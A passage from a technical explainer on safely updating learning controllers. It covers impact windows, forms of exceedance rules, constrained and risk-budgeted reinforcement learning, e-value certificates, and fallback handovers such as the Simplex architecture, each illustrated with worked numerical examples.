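Only 10.6% of the 100,000 trials ended with a single suspect, and the average number left was 3.62. This is roughly what we would expect from the available evidence. Removing a healthy component from the list takes 13.8 units of evidence, and each reading of it supplies 3.1 on average, so the controller must inspect it four or five times. In 36 rounds, the controller can inspect each of the eight components 4.5 times on average. No trial removed the faulty component, and the proof shows that the probability of that error is at most one in a million.

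Under this model, a change rule could use a graded response at the end of the window. If the cause of a problem is still unclear from the data, the controller can adopt a setting that is safe for every remaining explanation. That setting reduces performance less than one that has to be safe for all the original explanations.

Some plants allow an unlimited number of safe and informative tests. Saligrama's example is a vehicle that repeatedly brakes before a wall, returns to its starting point and learns its braking strength from each stop. If it chooses its speed using a cautious lower estimate of that strength, the average loss per run shrinks towards zero. If it uses the plain average of its measurements, the estimate is too high half the time, even after many runs, and the probability that it has hit the wall by the eleventh run is 82%. More data make the average more accurate, but the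 controller still has to subtract a margin for error. The guarantee for the cautious vehicle covers a single unknown constant, so it doesn't apply to brakes that wear out.

### Overlapping windows and late effects

If two changes have overlapping windows and performance falls, the operator may not know which to undo. Tsvetkov and Ali-Tolppa give an example with three reconfigured cells whose neighbourhoods overlap. When two cells between them deteriorate, any of the three changes could be the cause. Their monitor schedules the undo requests in separate time slots, starting with the change most likely to be responsible, and checks the network after each. If there are too few slots, it has to combine requests and may reverse harmless changes.

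Keeping the windows apart avoids the problem but slows every controller down. If five controllers share one impact area and each needs a one-day window, each can change a setting only once every five days. Staggering the starts is a compromise. If the second change comes halfway through the first window, the data from the first half still reflect only the first change, though they may be too few to detect a small effect.

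Other effects appear only after the window has closed. A new heating setpoint chosen in April may fail in January, and a more aggressive gain may wear out a valve over several years. A window of 100 seconds would have missed the slow gain drift in the simulations by Rohrs and colleagues. Blocking all changes for the longest possible delay would end adaptation, so the operator needs a second, longer observation period that doesn't block new changes. A record of past changes, like the one Bandh's relevance time preserves, helps trace a late fault to its cause.

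Small losses can also add up undetected over a series of windows. Suppose each of five changes lowers performance by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the monitor tests each with 25 readings against the state just before it. Each change has about an 87% chance of passing, and the chance that all five pass is about 50%. If they do, performance ends up half a standard deviation below its original level. Comparing each result with the approved baseline as well would reveal the accumulated loss.

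### When the plant changes during the window

Waiting also limits how fast a controller can adapt to changes in its plant. The tank's rule allows a step of 0.1 every 20 time units, so the gain can change by at most 0.005 per time unit. If the window grows to 63 time units to give the statistical test enough data at k = 0.5, this limit falls to about 0.0016. If pump wear requires the gain to change faster than that, the controller will never catch up, even though each change is well tested.

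A changing plant also distorts the test, so beyond a certain length, a longer window makes the result less reliable. Suppose the monitored quantity rises by a hundredth of a standard deviation per reading for reasons unrelated to the change. With 25 readings, the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 16%. With 100, a false alarm is almost certain, because the longer window averages out the noise but lets the drift accumulate.

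The best remedy for drift is a comparison group that drifts in the same way but does not get the change, such as the share of traffic that Pinterest keeps on its standard gains. A single reactor or aircraft has no such group, so its operator can instead subtract a drift estimated from earlier data, or alternate between the old and new settings if the loop has time to settle after each switch. A statistical test designed to be read at any time also lets operators end the window early when the result is clear.

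## How can a rule allow some exceedances and still be checked?

The operator needs a rule for judging the data collected during an impact window. The strictest rule is that the monitored quantity must never pass its limit. Often no controller can guarantee this, because a rare disturbance may be stronger than the actuator. Most rules therefore allow some exceedances, and the tank's rule allows one per window. Rules that sound equally strict can permit very different behaviour, and an operator can check only some of them against a single record of measurements.

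### Five forms of exceedance rule

- Never: the quantity stays within its limit at all times.
- Average: exceedances take up at most a given share of the time, or cost at most a given amount on average.
- Count per window: at most m exceedances occur in any K consecutive steps.
- Probability: the chance of an exceedance, in one step or over a whole run, is at most a given value.
- Size and duration: the larger an exceedance, the shorter it must be. Grid-connection standards have this form, in that a generator must ride through a deep voltage dip only briefly but a shallow one for longer.

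Suppose a monitor checks a plant once an hour for a year. The table shows whether one rule of each form permits each of three possible years.

| Rule | 87 hours in a row, 5% over the limit | 87 single hours, 100 hours apart, 5% over | One hour at three times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | no | no | no |
| At most 1% of the year | yes | yes | yes |
| At most 1 hour in any 100 | no | yes | yes |
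| At most a 5% chance of any exceedance in a year | unclear | unclear | unclear |
| At most 10% over, for at most 2 hours at a time | no | yes | no |

A yearly budget of 1% permits about 88 hours in a row above the limit. A rule allowing one hour in any 100 also permits about 88 hours a year, but they must be at least 100 hours apart. The cap on the size and duration of each exceedance doesn't restrict how often exceedances recur, so the plant could spend two of every three hours above its limit. The tank's rule prevents this by also capping the number of exceedances in each window.

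We can't tell whether the probability rule was met in any of the three years, because it also covers what could have happened. A controller may have a bad year with only a 1% risk, or a clean year despite a 50% risk. Checking such a rule takes many runs, a model of the plant or a statistical test.

### Limits on the average

The usual framework for safety limits in reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process describes a plant by its states, the available actions, the probabilities of the next state and the reward. The constrained version adds a cost cₜ for each step, for example 1 for an exceedance and 0 otherwise. As Tangri and Calliess (2026) explain in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, the learner then seeks the highest expected reward subject to

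E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ ℓ,

where ℓ is the cost limit and the discount factor γ, which is below 1, gives later costs less weight.

The expectation E averages over runs, so it can hide rare but complete failures. Suppose each run has 1,000 steps and the constraint allows an average of ten exceedances per run, without discounting. One policy has ten exceedances in every run. Another has none in 99 runs out of 100 and one at every step of the remaining run. Both average ten, so both satisfy the constraint.

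Discounting can hide late failures. Suppose each step above the limit counts as 1 before discounting. With γ = 0.99, a policy that exceeds the limit at every step from step 500 onward has a discounted total of about 0.66, which is less than the total of 1 for a single exceedance at the first step. A designer who cares about the whole life of a plant therefore needs a discount factor very close to 1, or no discounting.

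*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a stricter version, in which the total cost of a run must stay below its threshold with probability 1. The policy with one disastrous run in 100 therefore fails.

Limiting the probability of any exceedance during a run gives yet another result. The policy with ten exceedances in every run fails, while the one with 99 perfect runs passes if the permitted probability is 1%. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a suitable cost limit can imply such a probability limit, although the two aren't equivalent. The probability of at least one exceedance is never greater than the expected number of exceedances, so limiting the expected number to 0.01 also limits the probability to 1%. But that cost limit would reject the policy with 99 perfect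 runs, which the probability limit accepts.

### Risk per step and risk over a lifetime

A probability limit needs to state the period it covers. If the risk is 0.001 per step, the chance of at least one exceedance over 10,000 independent steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 99.995%. To keep that chance below 1%, the risk per step must be about one in a million.

If exceedances cluster, the same risk per step gives a much lower risk per run. Suppose they always come in bursts of 1,000 steps. A risk of 0.001 per step then means one burst per million steps on average. Only about 1% of runs of 10,000 steps contain any part of a burst, but most of those runs contain all 1,000 steps of it. An operator who knows only the risk per step can't tell frequent brief exceedances from rare long ones.

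### Counting exceedances in a sliding window

Window counts come from the study of computer programs with deadlines. In a hard real-time system, a program must meet every deadline. In a soft one it may miss some, usually without a predictable pattern. Bernat, Burns and Llamosí (2001), in *Weakly hard real-time systems*, proposed a middle course, in which a program may miss deadlines only in a clearly specified way. They defined four constraints, which Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2021) restate in *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints*. In any K consecutive runs of the program,

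- it misses at most m deadlines;
- it meets at least h deadlines;
- it misses at most m deadlines in a row;
- it meets at least h deadlines in a row.

The same constraints work for exceedances. The last is useful for a plant that needs several undisturbed steps to recover.

Bernat and colleagues also worked out when one constraint is stricter than another. At most one miss in any five steps implies at most two in any ten, because ten steps consist of two blocks of five. The reverse is false, since two misses in a row satisfy only the second rule. A shorter window is therefore stricter for the same average rate of misses. Salamun, Pavić and colleagues note in their 2023 survey, *Weakly Hard Real-Time Model for Control Systems*, that stability requires limits on both the number of misses and their distribution.

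The balanced stick shows how to check stability under such a rule. The base controller halves the lean at each step. If it misses its deadline and sends no command, the lean grows by 20% instead. Seven misses in ten steps multiply the lean by 0.5³ × 1.2⁷ ≈ 0.45, so the stick still returns to upright. Eight misses multiply the lean by 1.07, so the stick falls. *Convergence Rate Abstractions for Weakly-Hard Real-Time Control* (2019) derives a general criterion of this kind, in which the guaranteed rate of decay is a weighted average of the rates with no misses and with only misses.

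Here too, a stable system can be unsafe. Seven misses in a row multiply the lean by 3.6, so a stick that starts with a lean of 1.4 passes 5, beyond which it cannot recover. *SAW* (2020) presents a tool that checks whether a controlled system stays safe under a given limit on misses per window.

For a plant with several state components, the order of the misses matters too. Vreman and colleagues represent the rule as a graph whose paths are the permitted patterns of hits and misses. Each hit or miss multiplies the state by a matrix, and the researchers bound the largest long-run growth factor per step along any path. If this factor is below 1, the plant is stable under every permitted pattern, and therefore under any stricter rule, which permits only some of those patterns. The result depends on what happens after a miss, for example whether the actuator holds its last command or returns to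 zero.

A window rule can also apply to the learner's choices. Hosseini, Abbasi-Yadkori and Vakili (2026), in *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints*, study learners that must keep every block of w consecutive actions within a permitted set. To follow such a rule, the learner has to remember its last w − 1 actions. The tank's step limit is a rule of this kind with w = 2, because it compares each gain with the one before.

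Hosseini and colleagues prove that a window rule can make learning impossible even when it permits good constant actions. For example, if all actions in a window must be equal, the learner can never change its first action, and its loss may grow in proportion to the length of the run. If the learner can always move between constant actions within a fixed number of steps, its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. In the tank, ten updates are enough to cross the whole permitted range. Hosseini and colleagues assume the learner knows in advance which sequences are allowed. A rule about the plant's state is harder to obey because the learner must predict the effects of its actions.

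### Earning and spending safety margin

Counting exceedances ignores their size, and one large exceedance may do more harm than several small ones. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed, 2025) limits both the number and the severity of bad steps in a window.

The method uses a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For a car near a pedestrian, h is the distance between them minus the minimum safe distance. The controller may let h shrink by at most a fixed share of its current value per step, for example from 10 to 9 metres but not to 8. If every step satisfies this condition, h never becomes negative, so the car always keeps at least the minimum safe distance.

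Chang and colleagues write the progress of h as

h(k+1) ≥ μ · h(k) + c · r(k),

where μ is the decay factor, c is a positive constant and r is the residual, the amount by which an action surpasses the barrier condition. A negative residual means that the action falls short of the condition. A good step has a residual of at least δ. Any other step is bad, even if its residual is positive and the car is far from danger. The certificate assumes that no residual is ever below −ν, and that at most M of any W consecutive steps are bad.

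Take μ = 0.9, with at most two bad steps in ten. The worst case puts the bad steps last, because the margin gained earlier has decayed by then. At the end of the window, the eight good steps have added at least

cδ(0.9² + 0.9³ + … + 0.9⁹) ≈ 4.61cδ,

and the two bad steps have removed at most cν(1 + 0.9) = 1.9cν. If the window started in the safe set, it also ends there provided that ν is at most 4.61δ/1.9 ≈ 2.43δ. The general condition is

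ν ≤ δ · μᴹ(1 − μᵂ⁻ᴹ) / (1 − μᴹ).

Each of the two bad steps may therefore fall short by up to 2.43 times the margin that a good step must gain. Without decay, the factor would be 4. With decay, allowing three bad steps in ten would lower the factor from 2.43 to 1.40.

The certificate covers the end of a window but not every moment within it. A car that starts at the edge of the safe set can leave it on a bad first step. In the example, starting with h of at least 5.7cδ prevents this. Once the first ten states are safe, all later ones are too, because each ends a window that began in the safe set.

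Chang and colleagues use the count to switch between two safety filters. The fast filter ignores uncertainty about positions and allows violations of the barrier condition at a penalty. The cautious filter considers many possible positions and limits the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, but takes more than twice as long to compute. The researchers allowed one bad step in five and ran 1,500 simulations of a car among one to three pedestrians. The table gives the results of 300 runs in the hardest case, which had three pedestrians and position measurements off by up to 5 metres in each direction.

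| Controller | Runs without collision | Average closest distance | Average deviation from path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 67% | 6.3 m | 3.9 m |
| Cautious filter only | 98% | 11.3 m | 4.2 m |
| Switch when the count reaches its limit | 96% | 8.3 m | 3.6 m |
| Switch only if the fast filter also finds no solution | 94% | 7.1 m | 3.2 m |

The switching controllers avoided most of the fast filter's collisions and stayed closer to the path than the cautious filter. In another comparison, they used the cautious filter in only about 1 to 3% of steps. But the distances and deviations cover only successful runs, and the difference between the two switching rules could be due to chance.

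The controllers didn't enforce all the theorem's assumptions, so the collisions in 4 to 6% of the switching runs don't contradict it. The fast filter penalises a low residual but doesn't strictly keep it at or above −ν, and switching to the cautious filter doesn't guarantee that the next steps are good. Chang and colleagues also warn that switching can't restore safety once no available action can bring the car back into the safe set.

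### Testing a risk while the controller runs

A barrier condition relies on a model to predict the next state. Because the model may be too optimistic, a controller can subtract a safety margin c from the predicted h. A large margin slows a robot or forces it into detours. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) starts from a large margin known to be sufficient and uses measurements to justify smaller ones.

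After each step, the controller compares the actual h with the prediction. An exceedance occurs if h falls short by more than c. The exceedance risk is the probability of this event in the next step, given everything known when the controller acts. The test tries to refute the hypothesis that this risk has been at least α at every step. Its evidence E starts at 1, and each reading multiplies it by

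1 + λ(α − Z),

where Z is 1 for an exceedance and 0 otherwise, and λ determines how strongly a single reading counts.

In the paper's example, α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5. A reading without an exceedance multiplies E by 1.05, and an exceedance multiplies it by 0.55. If the true risk is 10%, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, and if the risk is higher, the average is below 1. In these cases, E behaves like a gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game, and by Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Statisticians call such a measure of evidence an e-value.

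For an error level of 5%, the threshold is 20. Since 1.05⁶² is about 20.6, 62 readings in a row without an exceedance are enough to reject a risk of 10% or more. One exceedance raises the number of readings needed to 75.

A conventional test with a fixed number of readings would need only 29 clean readings, because the chance of getting 29 clean readings at a risk of 10% is 4.7%. But an operator who keeps taking readings until 29 in a row are clean will eventually succeed even at that risk, after about 200 readings on average. The e-value test stays valid however often the operator checks the results. With the largest permitted λ, it would also need only 29 clean readings, but a single exceedance would then permanently reduce the evidence to zero.

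### A certificate about the past

Rejecting the hypothesis shows only that the risk was below α at some moment before the certificate. It doesn't identify the moment or show that the risk is still low. In an example by Trakas and colleagues using simulated share prices, an exceedance was a daily loss above a given limit. The test certified a limit of 2.3% on day 725, but the risk of a larger loss later rose above α again.

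To use a certificate in the present, the controller needs a bound on how much the risk can have risen since then. Trakas and colleagues assume that the rise is at most

Lₓ|x(t) − x(s)| + Lᵤ|u(t) − u(s)| + Δ(t),

where s is the past moment, x is the state and u is the action. The constants Lₓ and Lᵤ describe how sensitive the risk is to each, and Δ covers changes in the disturbances. Since s is unknown, the controller uses the largest value over the whole test period. If the permitted risk is 30% and the certificate used α = 25%, the controller may use the smaller margin only while this bound is at most 5 percentage points. Otherwise it chooses another certified margin or returns to the original one. New tests start at regular intervals so that recent certificates can replace old ones.

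This bound can't be derived from the measurements alone. In their experiments, Trakas and colleagues derived it from a model of the robot, the shapes of the obstacles, the directions and maximum size of the disturbances, and a limit on how quickly the disturbances could change. If any of these is wrong, the guarantee no longer applies.

The researchers simulated a wheeled robot in a maze, running each method 200 times with a permitted risk of 30% per step. The e-value results below use α = 25% and an error level of 20%.

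| Method | Average margin, as a share of the largest | Steps that broke the barrier condition | Runs in which the risk passed 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest margin throughout | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| E-values, simplest bound on rising risk | 97% | 0.1% | 0% |
| E-values, tightest bound | 52% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Quantile tracking | 50% | 8.0% | 65.5% |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 22% | 15.8% | 99.5% |

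The robot finished in an average of 51.3 seconds with the tightest bound and 54.4 seconds with the largest margin. It gained almost nothing with the simplest bound, so most of the benefit came from knowing more about the robot and its surroundings. A broken barrier condition means only that h shrank faster than permitted, so it doesn't necessarily mean a collision.

Even a valid limit per step may give little assurance about a whole journey. Trakas and colleagues prove that the probability of leaving the safe set within n steps of the first possible certificate is at most

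δ + 1 − (1 − α₀)ⁿ,

where α₀ is the permitted risk per step. With the maze's values of δ = 0.2 and α₀ = 0.3, this reaches 1 at the fifth step and then excludes nothing. A 1% risk over 10,000 steps would require a limit of about one in a million per step, and certifying that at the 5% level would take about three million clean readings.

### Controlling the average over time

Quantile tracking and adaptive conformal inference did badly in the table's last column because they have a different aim, which is to keep the average frequency of exceedances near a target. Conformal methods use past prediction errors to set a band that should contain a chosen share of future errors. Adaptive versions widen or narrow the band as data arrive. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, give the standard update:

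a(k+1) = a(k) + g · (α − e(k)).

Here α is the target share of misses, e is 1 if the error fell outside the band and 0 otherwise, and g is the step size. Lowering a widens the band. With α = 0.1 and g = 0.01, each miss lowers a by 0.009 and each success raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when one prediction in ten misses, so the long-run share of misses approaches 10% even if the plant changes in unforeseen ways. The method works without a model of the disturbances or a bound on how fast risk can rise.

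The average can still include a long run of misses. In the worst case, 900 successes raise a from 0.1 to 1, and about 112 misses in a row can follow before the band covers everything again. The overall miss rate is still 11%, close to the target. The yearly budget has the same weakness, since it permits 88 hours of exceedance in a row.

Wu and colleagues criticise a further weakness, which they call "severity-blindness": the update is the same for a near miss and a catastrophe. Their version replaces e with

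e · (1 + β · cost),

where the cost is zero inside the allowed region and rises to 1 for the worst violation. With β = 4, the worst violation lowers a by 0.049 instead of 0.009, so the controller becomes cautious more than five times as quickly. They prove limits on both the long-run frequency and the average cost of violations. In their experiments, both were lower than with the standard method. But an average cost still lets many small violations balance one large one, whereas a limit on size and duration can forbid the large one outright.

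### One risk budget for all future updates

Risk also accumulates over updates. If each update has an independent 5% chance of installing an unsafe policy, the chance that at least one of 20 does so is 64%. Tangri and Calliess keep the total risk below a fixed limit over an unlimited number of updates. In the simplest form of their scheme, the first test may use half of this limit, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth and so on, and these fractions add up to 1.

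With a total risk allowance of 7.5%, the first test has an error level of 3.75% and the tenth 0.07%. The tenth test is about 55 times as strict but needs only slightly more than twice as much data, because the amount of data grows with the logarithm of the strictness. The full method also passes a successful test's risk allowance to the next test, so successful updates don't use up the total.

The method tests each new policy before it controls the plant, using only runs of the current safe policy. It gives more weight to runs whose actions the new policy would have been more likely to choose. To compute a run's weight, it divides the new policy's probability of each action by the current policy's and multiplies these ratios together. It then tests whether the weighted average cost is below the limit, with evidence that grows and shrinks as in the e-value test.

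The weighted estimate is most reliable when the policy changes little. If the ratio is 1.05 at every step, the weight after 100 steps is 131, and a few runs can dominate the estimate. If the old policy never takes an action that the new one prefers, its runs contain no information about that action. Limiting how far the policy may change in one update therefore also makes the update easier to test. The proof requires a known upper limit on the weights. In practice the method truncates larger weights, which can make an unsafe policy look safer than it is.

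Tangri and Calliess trained policies in deliberately optimistic simulators and tested them in other simulations that stood in for the real systems. The tasks were a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that had to avoid hazards, and an icy lake. Over 20 training runs per task, their method kept within its total risk limit of 10%, including 2.5% for the initial policy. It earned more reward than the two other methods that stayed safe. Constrained policy optimisation, which learned directly on the stand-in systems, earned the most reward but frequently installed policies whose costs exceeded the limit.

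The guarantee covers the average cost of each installed policy, so individual runs can still contain exceedances. It assumes independent runs from the same starting conditions on a plant that doesn't change. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many plants run continuously and change over time.

Mestres and colleagues instead adjust every training step to keep the policy close to its safety limit. They allow the same failure probability for each update, so the total allowed probability grows in proportion to the number of updates. The number of runs their theorem requires per update grows slightly faster than the number of weights in the network. They used the method to train policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone, but note that the practical version doesn't meet all the theorem's assumptions.

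### What a limited number of runs can show about stability

Stability concerns what happens over unlimited time, whereas every test ends. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, try to bridge this gap with M runs of T steps each. They measure the average change of a Lyapunov function, adjusted so that the required fall is larger when the plant is further from rest. If this average is at most −ε and the runs are long enough, they conclude that the plant is stable with a probability of at least

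1 − exp(−2M · [(ε − 2b₁T^(γ−1)) / b₂]²).

Stability here means that the expected squared distance from rest tends to zero. The constants b₁ and b₂ depend on how large the Lyapunov function can become, and γ, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the plant approaches its long-run behaviour. More runs reduce the risk that the plant looks stable only by chance, and longer runs reduce the error from stopping early. The method needs no model of the plant, but it assumes that the plant settles into a single long-run pattern and that γ limits how slowly this happens, which finite runs can't confirm.

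The theorem can require a huge amount of data. Han and colleagues trained a policy to balance a pole on a simulated cart, using 20 runs of 250 steps per update. With the constants they list, the theorem requires at least 150,000 steps per run. Even with runs of unlimited length, 95% confidence in a fall of only ε = 0.0001 would take more than 90 billion runs. The trained policy did stabilise the pole and cart in the simulations they show, while a standard learning method left them oscillating, but the theorem doesn't certify this result.

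A simpler calculation gives a weaker but usable conclusion. If 20 independent runs contain no failure, an operator can reject, at the 5% level, a failure probability above 14% per run. Rejecting a probability above 1% takes 299 runs without a failure. These conclusions apply only to the conditions and duration of the tests, so the tests could still miss a gain drift as slow as the one Rohrs and colleagues simulated.

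## What should happen once a limit is exceeded?

Common responses to exceeding a limit differ in how much of the controller they replace and what they require to be safe.

| Response | What it needs in order to be safe |
|---|---|
| Clip the action | At least one permitted action that is still safe in the present state |
| Freeze learning | Current settings that are themselves safe |
| Restore the last approved settings | An approved controller that can recover the plant from its present state |
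| Hand over to a fallback controller | The same ability to recover, and independence from whatever has failed |
| Stop the plant | A safe resting state and a safe way to reach it |

Freezing, clipping and stopping each fail on some plants. Freezing the tank's gain after it has drifted to 1.6 keeps the loop unstable. Clipping can't keep the stick balanced once its lean passes 5. A train can stop safely on its track, but the stick falls as soon as its motor stops.

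### Setting the alarm early enough

A fallback controller can only help if it takes over while recovery is still possible. The stick, which follows x⁺ = 1.2x + u with |u| ≤ 1, is recoverable only below a lean of 5. Suppose the worst policy, which always pushes in the direction of the lean, acts for n steps between the last reading that raised no alarm and the handover. A lean of x then grows to

1.2ⁿ(x + 5) − 5.

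This stays below 5 only if x is below 10/1.2ⁿ − 5. For three steps, that bound is 10/1.728 − 5 ≈ 0.79, so the alarm threshold is less than a sixth of the lean at which recovery becomes impossible. The table compares this policy with one whose action is limited to 0.2, while the fallback controller keeps the full range of 1.

| Steps before handover | Alarm threshold, policy limit 1 | Alarm threshold, policy limit 0.2 |
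|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 3.17 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 2.47 |
| 4 | none | 1.89 |

A delay of zero means that the monitor checks each command before it reaches the motor. With a delay of four steps and a policy limit of 1, no threshold is low enough, because the policy can push even an upright stick past the point of recovery. At the same policy limit, gusts of up to 0.3 lower the threshold for a two-step delay from 1.94 to 0.44, and with a three-step delay they leave no threshold that works.

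Slow sensors, computing time and statistical averaging all add to the delay. A monitor that collects 25 readings before each decision may be right for judging performance, but it is too slow to protect the stick. Such a plant also needs a faster alarm that reacts to single readings.

### Why old settings don't bring back the old state

Undoing a change restores the controller's earlier settings but doesn't immediately return the plant to its earlier state. In a mobile network this may matter little, because coverage soon recovers once an undo request restores an antenna's angle. A plant with momentum or delay may not recover as quickly.

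With the tank at k = 1.2 after the 8 cm surge, the rule restores k = 0.5 when the level falls 5 cm below its target, which is the second exceedance in the window. The controller is still using readings taken when the level was above the target, so the pump keeps drawing water off, but more slowly. The level falls to 5.25 cm below the target, compared with 5.6 cm without intervention, and the pipe at 5 cm is exposed either way. An alarm at 4.5 cm would have kept the pipe covered, because the level would have fallen only 4.96 cm below the target.

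A PID controller also stores accumulated past error. Unless the software resets it, the restored gains multiply an error that built up under the bad ones.

### The Simplex arrangement

The best-known design for a handover is the Simplex architecture. *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) describes it as a way for engineers to change control software safely while the system is running. The architecture pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, verified one, and a decision module chooses between them.

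Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains that it may be impossible to tell whether a complex controller's command is correct, so the decision module only has to determine whether the simple controller could still stabilise the plant after that command. If not, the module rejects the command. Otherwise it accepts the command, even though it may be incorrect. For the stick, this means accepting any u that keeps |1.2x + u| below 5. At a lean of 3 the module accepts every permitted action, but at a lean of 4 it accepts only those below 0.2.

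Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise. A fallback can also be a single manoeuvre. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes how the ground-collision avoidance system Auto GCAS uses a predefined roll and pull-up. <br>

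Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the complex controller do not corrupt the simple one, that the simple one runs on time, and that it works correctly under every fault the design allows for. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a second approach, which makes no assumptions about the fallback controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) take this approach in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* and prove that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback. Both approaches require the plant to behave as the design assumes. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that a physical failure can change the plant so much that the original Simplex design no longer works.

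A simpler decision module uses only the present state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains that designers commonly shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the state can move in one time step, and switch to the fallback controller when the state leaves the smaller region. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) did this for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. They trained its main controller by reinforcement learning and used a slower geometric steering rule as the fallback. To find the recoverable region, they simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. The largest deviation from the path within that region was 0.681 metres. The robot can move 0.05 metres in one control period, so they set the switching threshold at 0.631 metres.

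On a track with sharp corners, a deliberately undertrained policy strayed up to 2.75 metres from the path by itself and up to 0.94 metres under Simplex. The robot went well beyond the computed 0.681 metres because the simulated paths hadn't included such corners, and it stayed within the 1-metre limit only because there was spare distance. The fully trained policy strayed up to 1.38 metres alone and 0.71 metres under Simplex. On this track, however, the combination was no faster than the fallback alone, at 0.49 metres per second, and its average error was slightly larger. On a smooth track, the combination was 9% faster than the fallback and followed the path more closely.

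### Handing control back

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the fallback in the traditional Simplex design keeps control permanently once it takes over. A learning controller would then never regain control, so they add a rule for handing control back and retrain the policy after a failure.

Returning control to the policy too early can start a cycle. Suppose the stick's fallback takes over above a lean of 3 and returns control as soon as the lean is below 3. A bad policy can push the lean from just under 3 to 4.6 in one step. The fallback needs about nine steps at full strength to undo this, and then the policy pushes the stick over again. Without wind the stick never falls, but it spends most of its time so close to a lean the fallback can't correct that a few gusts could topple it.

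Repeated handovers can also make a loop unstable even if both controllers are stable by themselves, as happened with the pair of settings that diverged under quarter-cycle switching. One remedy is a dwell time, a minimum period before control can switch again. Jäger and colleagues kept their robot's fallback in control for 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery in their simulations, and this contributed to the robot's low average speed.

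In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed wait with a condition on an energy function V. The fallback returns control only when V ≤ α · c, where c marks the edge of a certified region and α is below 1. The gap between this smaller region and the alarm boundary prevents rapid switching, so they argue that a dwell time is unnecessary. But although V decreases while the fallback is in control, it is not guaranteed to decrease under the learned controller. Each hand-back therefore starts from a recoverable state, but the cycle of handovers could continue indefinitely. A limit on the number of handovers would end the cycle. The tank's rule sets that limit at one, since learning stops until a person restarts it.

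In the same work, the decision module accepts a command if at least one of several fallback controllers could recover from the predicted state. This allows the learned controller more freedom than a single fallback would. The decision module took at most 4.13 milliseconds, less than a tenth of the control period. Jäger and colleagues chose switching over blending, in which the fallback's share of the command grows smoothly near the boundary, partly because blended commands can cancel each other. If the policy outputs +1 and the stick's fallback outputs −1, an equal blend gives 0, and a lean of 3 grows to 3.6.

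### A supervisor for learned PID gains

Lakhani, Chowdhury and Lu (2021), in *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning*, apply a handover to the three gains of a PID controller:

1. Run the plant for one episode with cautious baseline gains and record the error score R, based on the squared errors.
2. Let the learning algorithm choose new gains and keep them constant for the next episode.
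3. Add up the squared errors as the episode proceeds.
4. If the running score passes λR, where λ is at least 1, restore the baseline gains for the rest of the episode.
5. Assign the score of the whole episode to the gains that the algorithm chose, update the algorithm and return to step 2.

The stability proof assumes that the baseline loop is exponentially stable. If the handover happens at time t₁, the output y then satisfies

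|y(t)| ≤ m · e^(−α(t − t₁)) · |y(t₁)|

for some positive constants m and α. Lakhani and colleagues argue that the finite threshold keeps y(t₁) bounded, so the output decays to zero.

The weak point is that a bounded state may still be unrecoverable. The proof defines exponential stability only for starting points within some distance of rest, and the running score doesn't ensure that the plant is still that close. Under the worst policy, the stick's squared leans add up to 19.1 after three steps and 47.9 after four. The sum would therefore exceed a threshold of 20 only at the fourth step, when the lean is already 5.37. This weakness matters less for the simulated plant, which is stable without control and has a limited input.

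That plant responds to its input only after 10 seconds, and each episode lasted 200 seconds. Learning settled within 2,000 episodes both with and without the supervisor. With the supervisor, no episode's reward fell below −20, compared with about −40 in the worst episodes without it. Lakhani and colleagues also report that all the "implemented" gains were stable, but this is weaker evidence because they count only gains in use at the end of an episode, which excludes any unstable gains that ran until the alarm. They also labelled gains unstable using an error threshold of 15, the same value that triggered the supervisor.

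In another test, the plant's gain rose gradually from 0.3 to 0.5. The learning algorithm adapted, but the performance of the fixed baseline gains declined and never recovered. A fallback approved for a new plant may therefore need to be checked again as the plant ages.

### Allowing only actions that reduce an energy function

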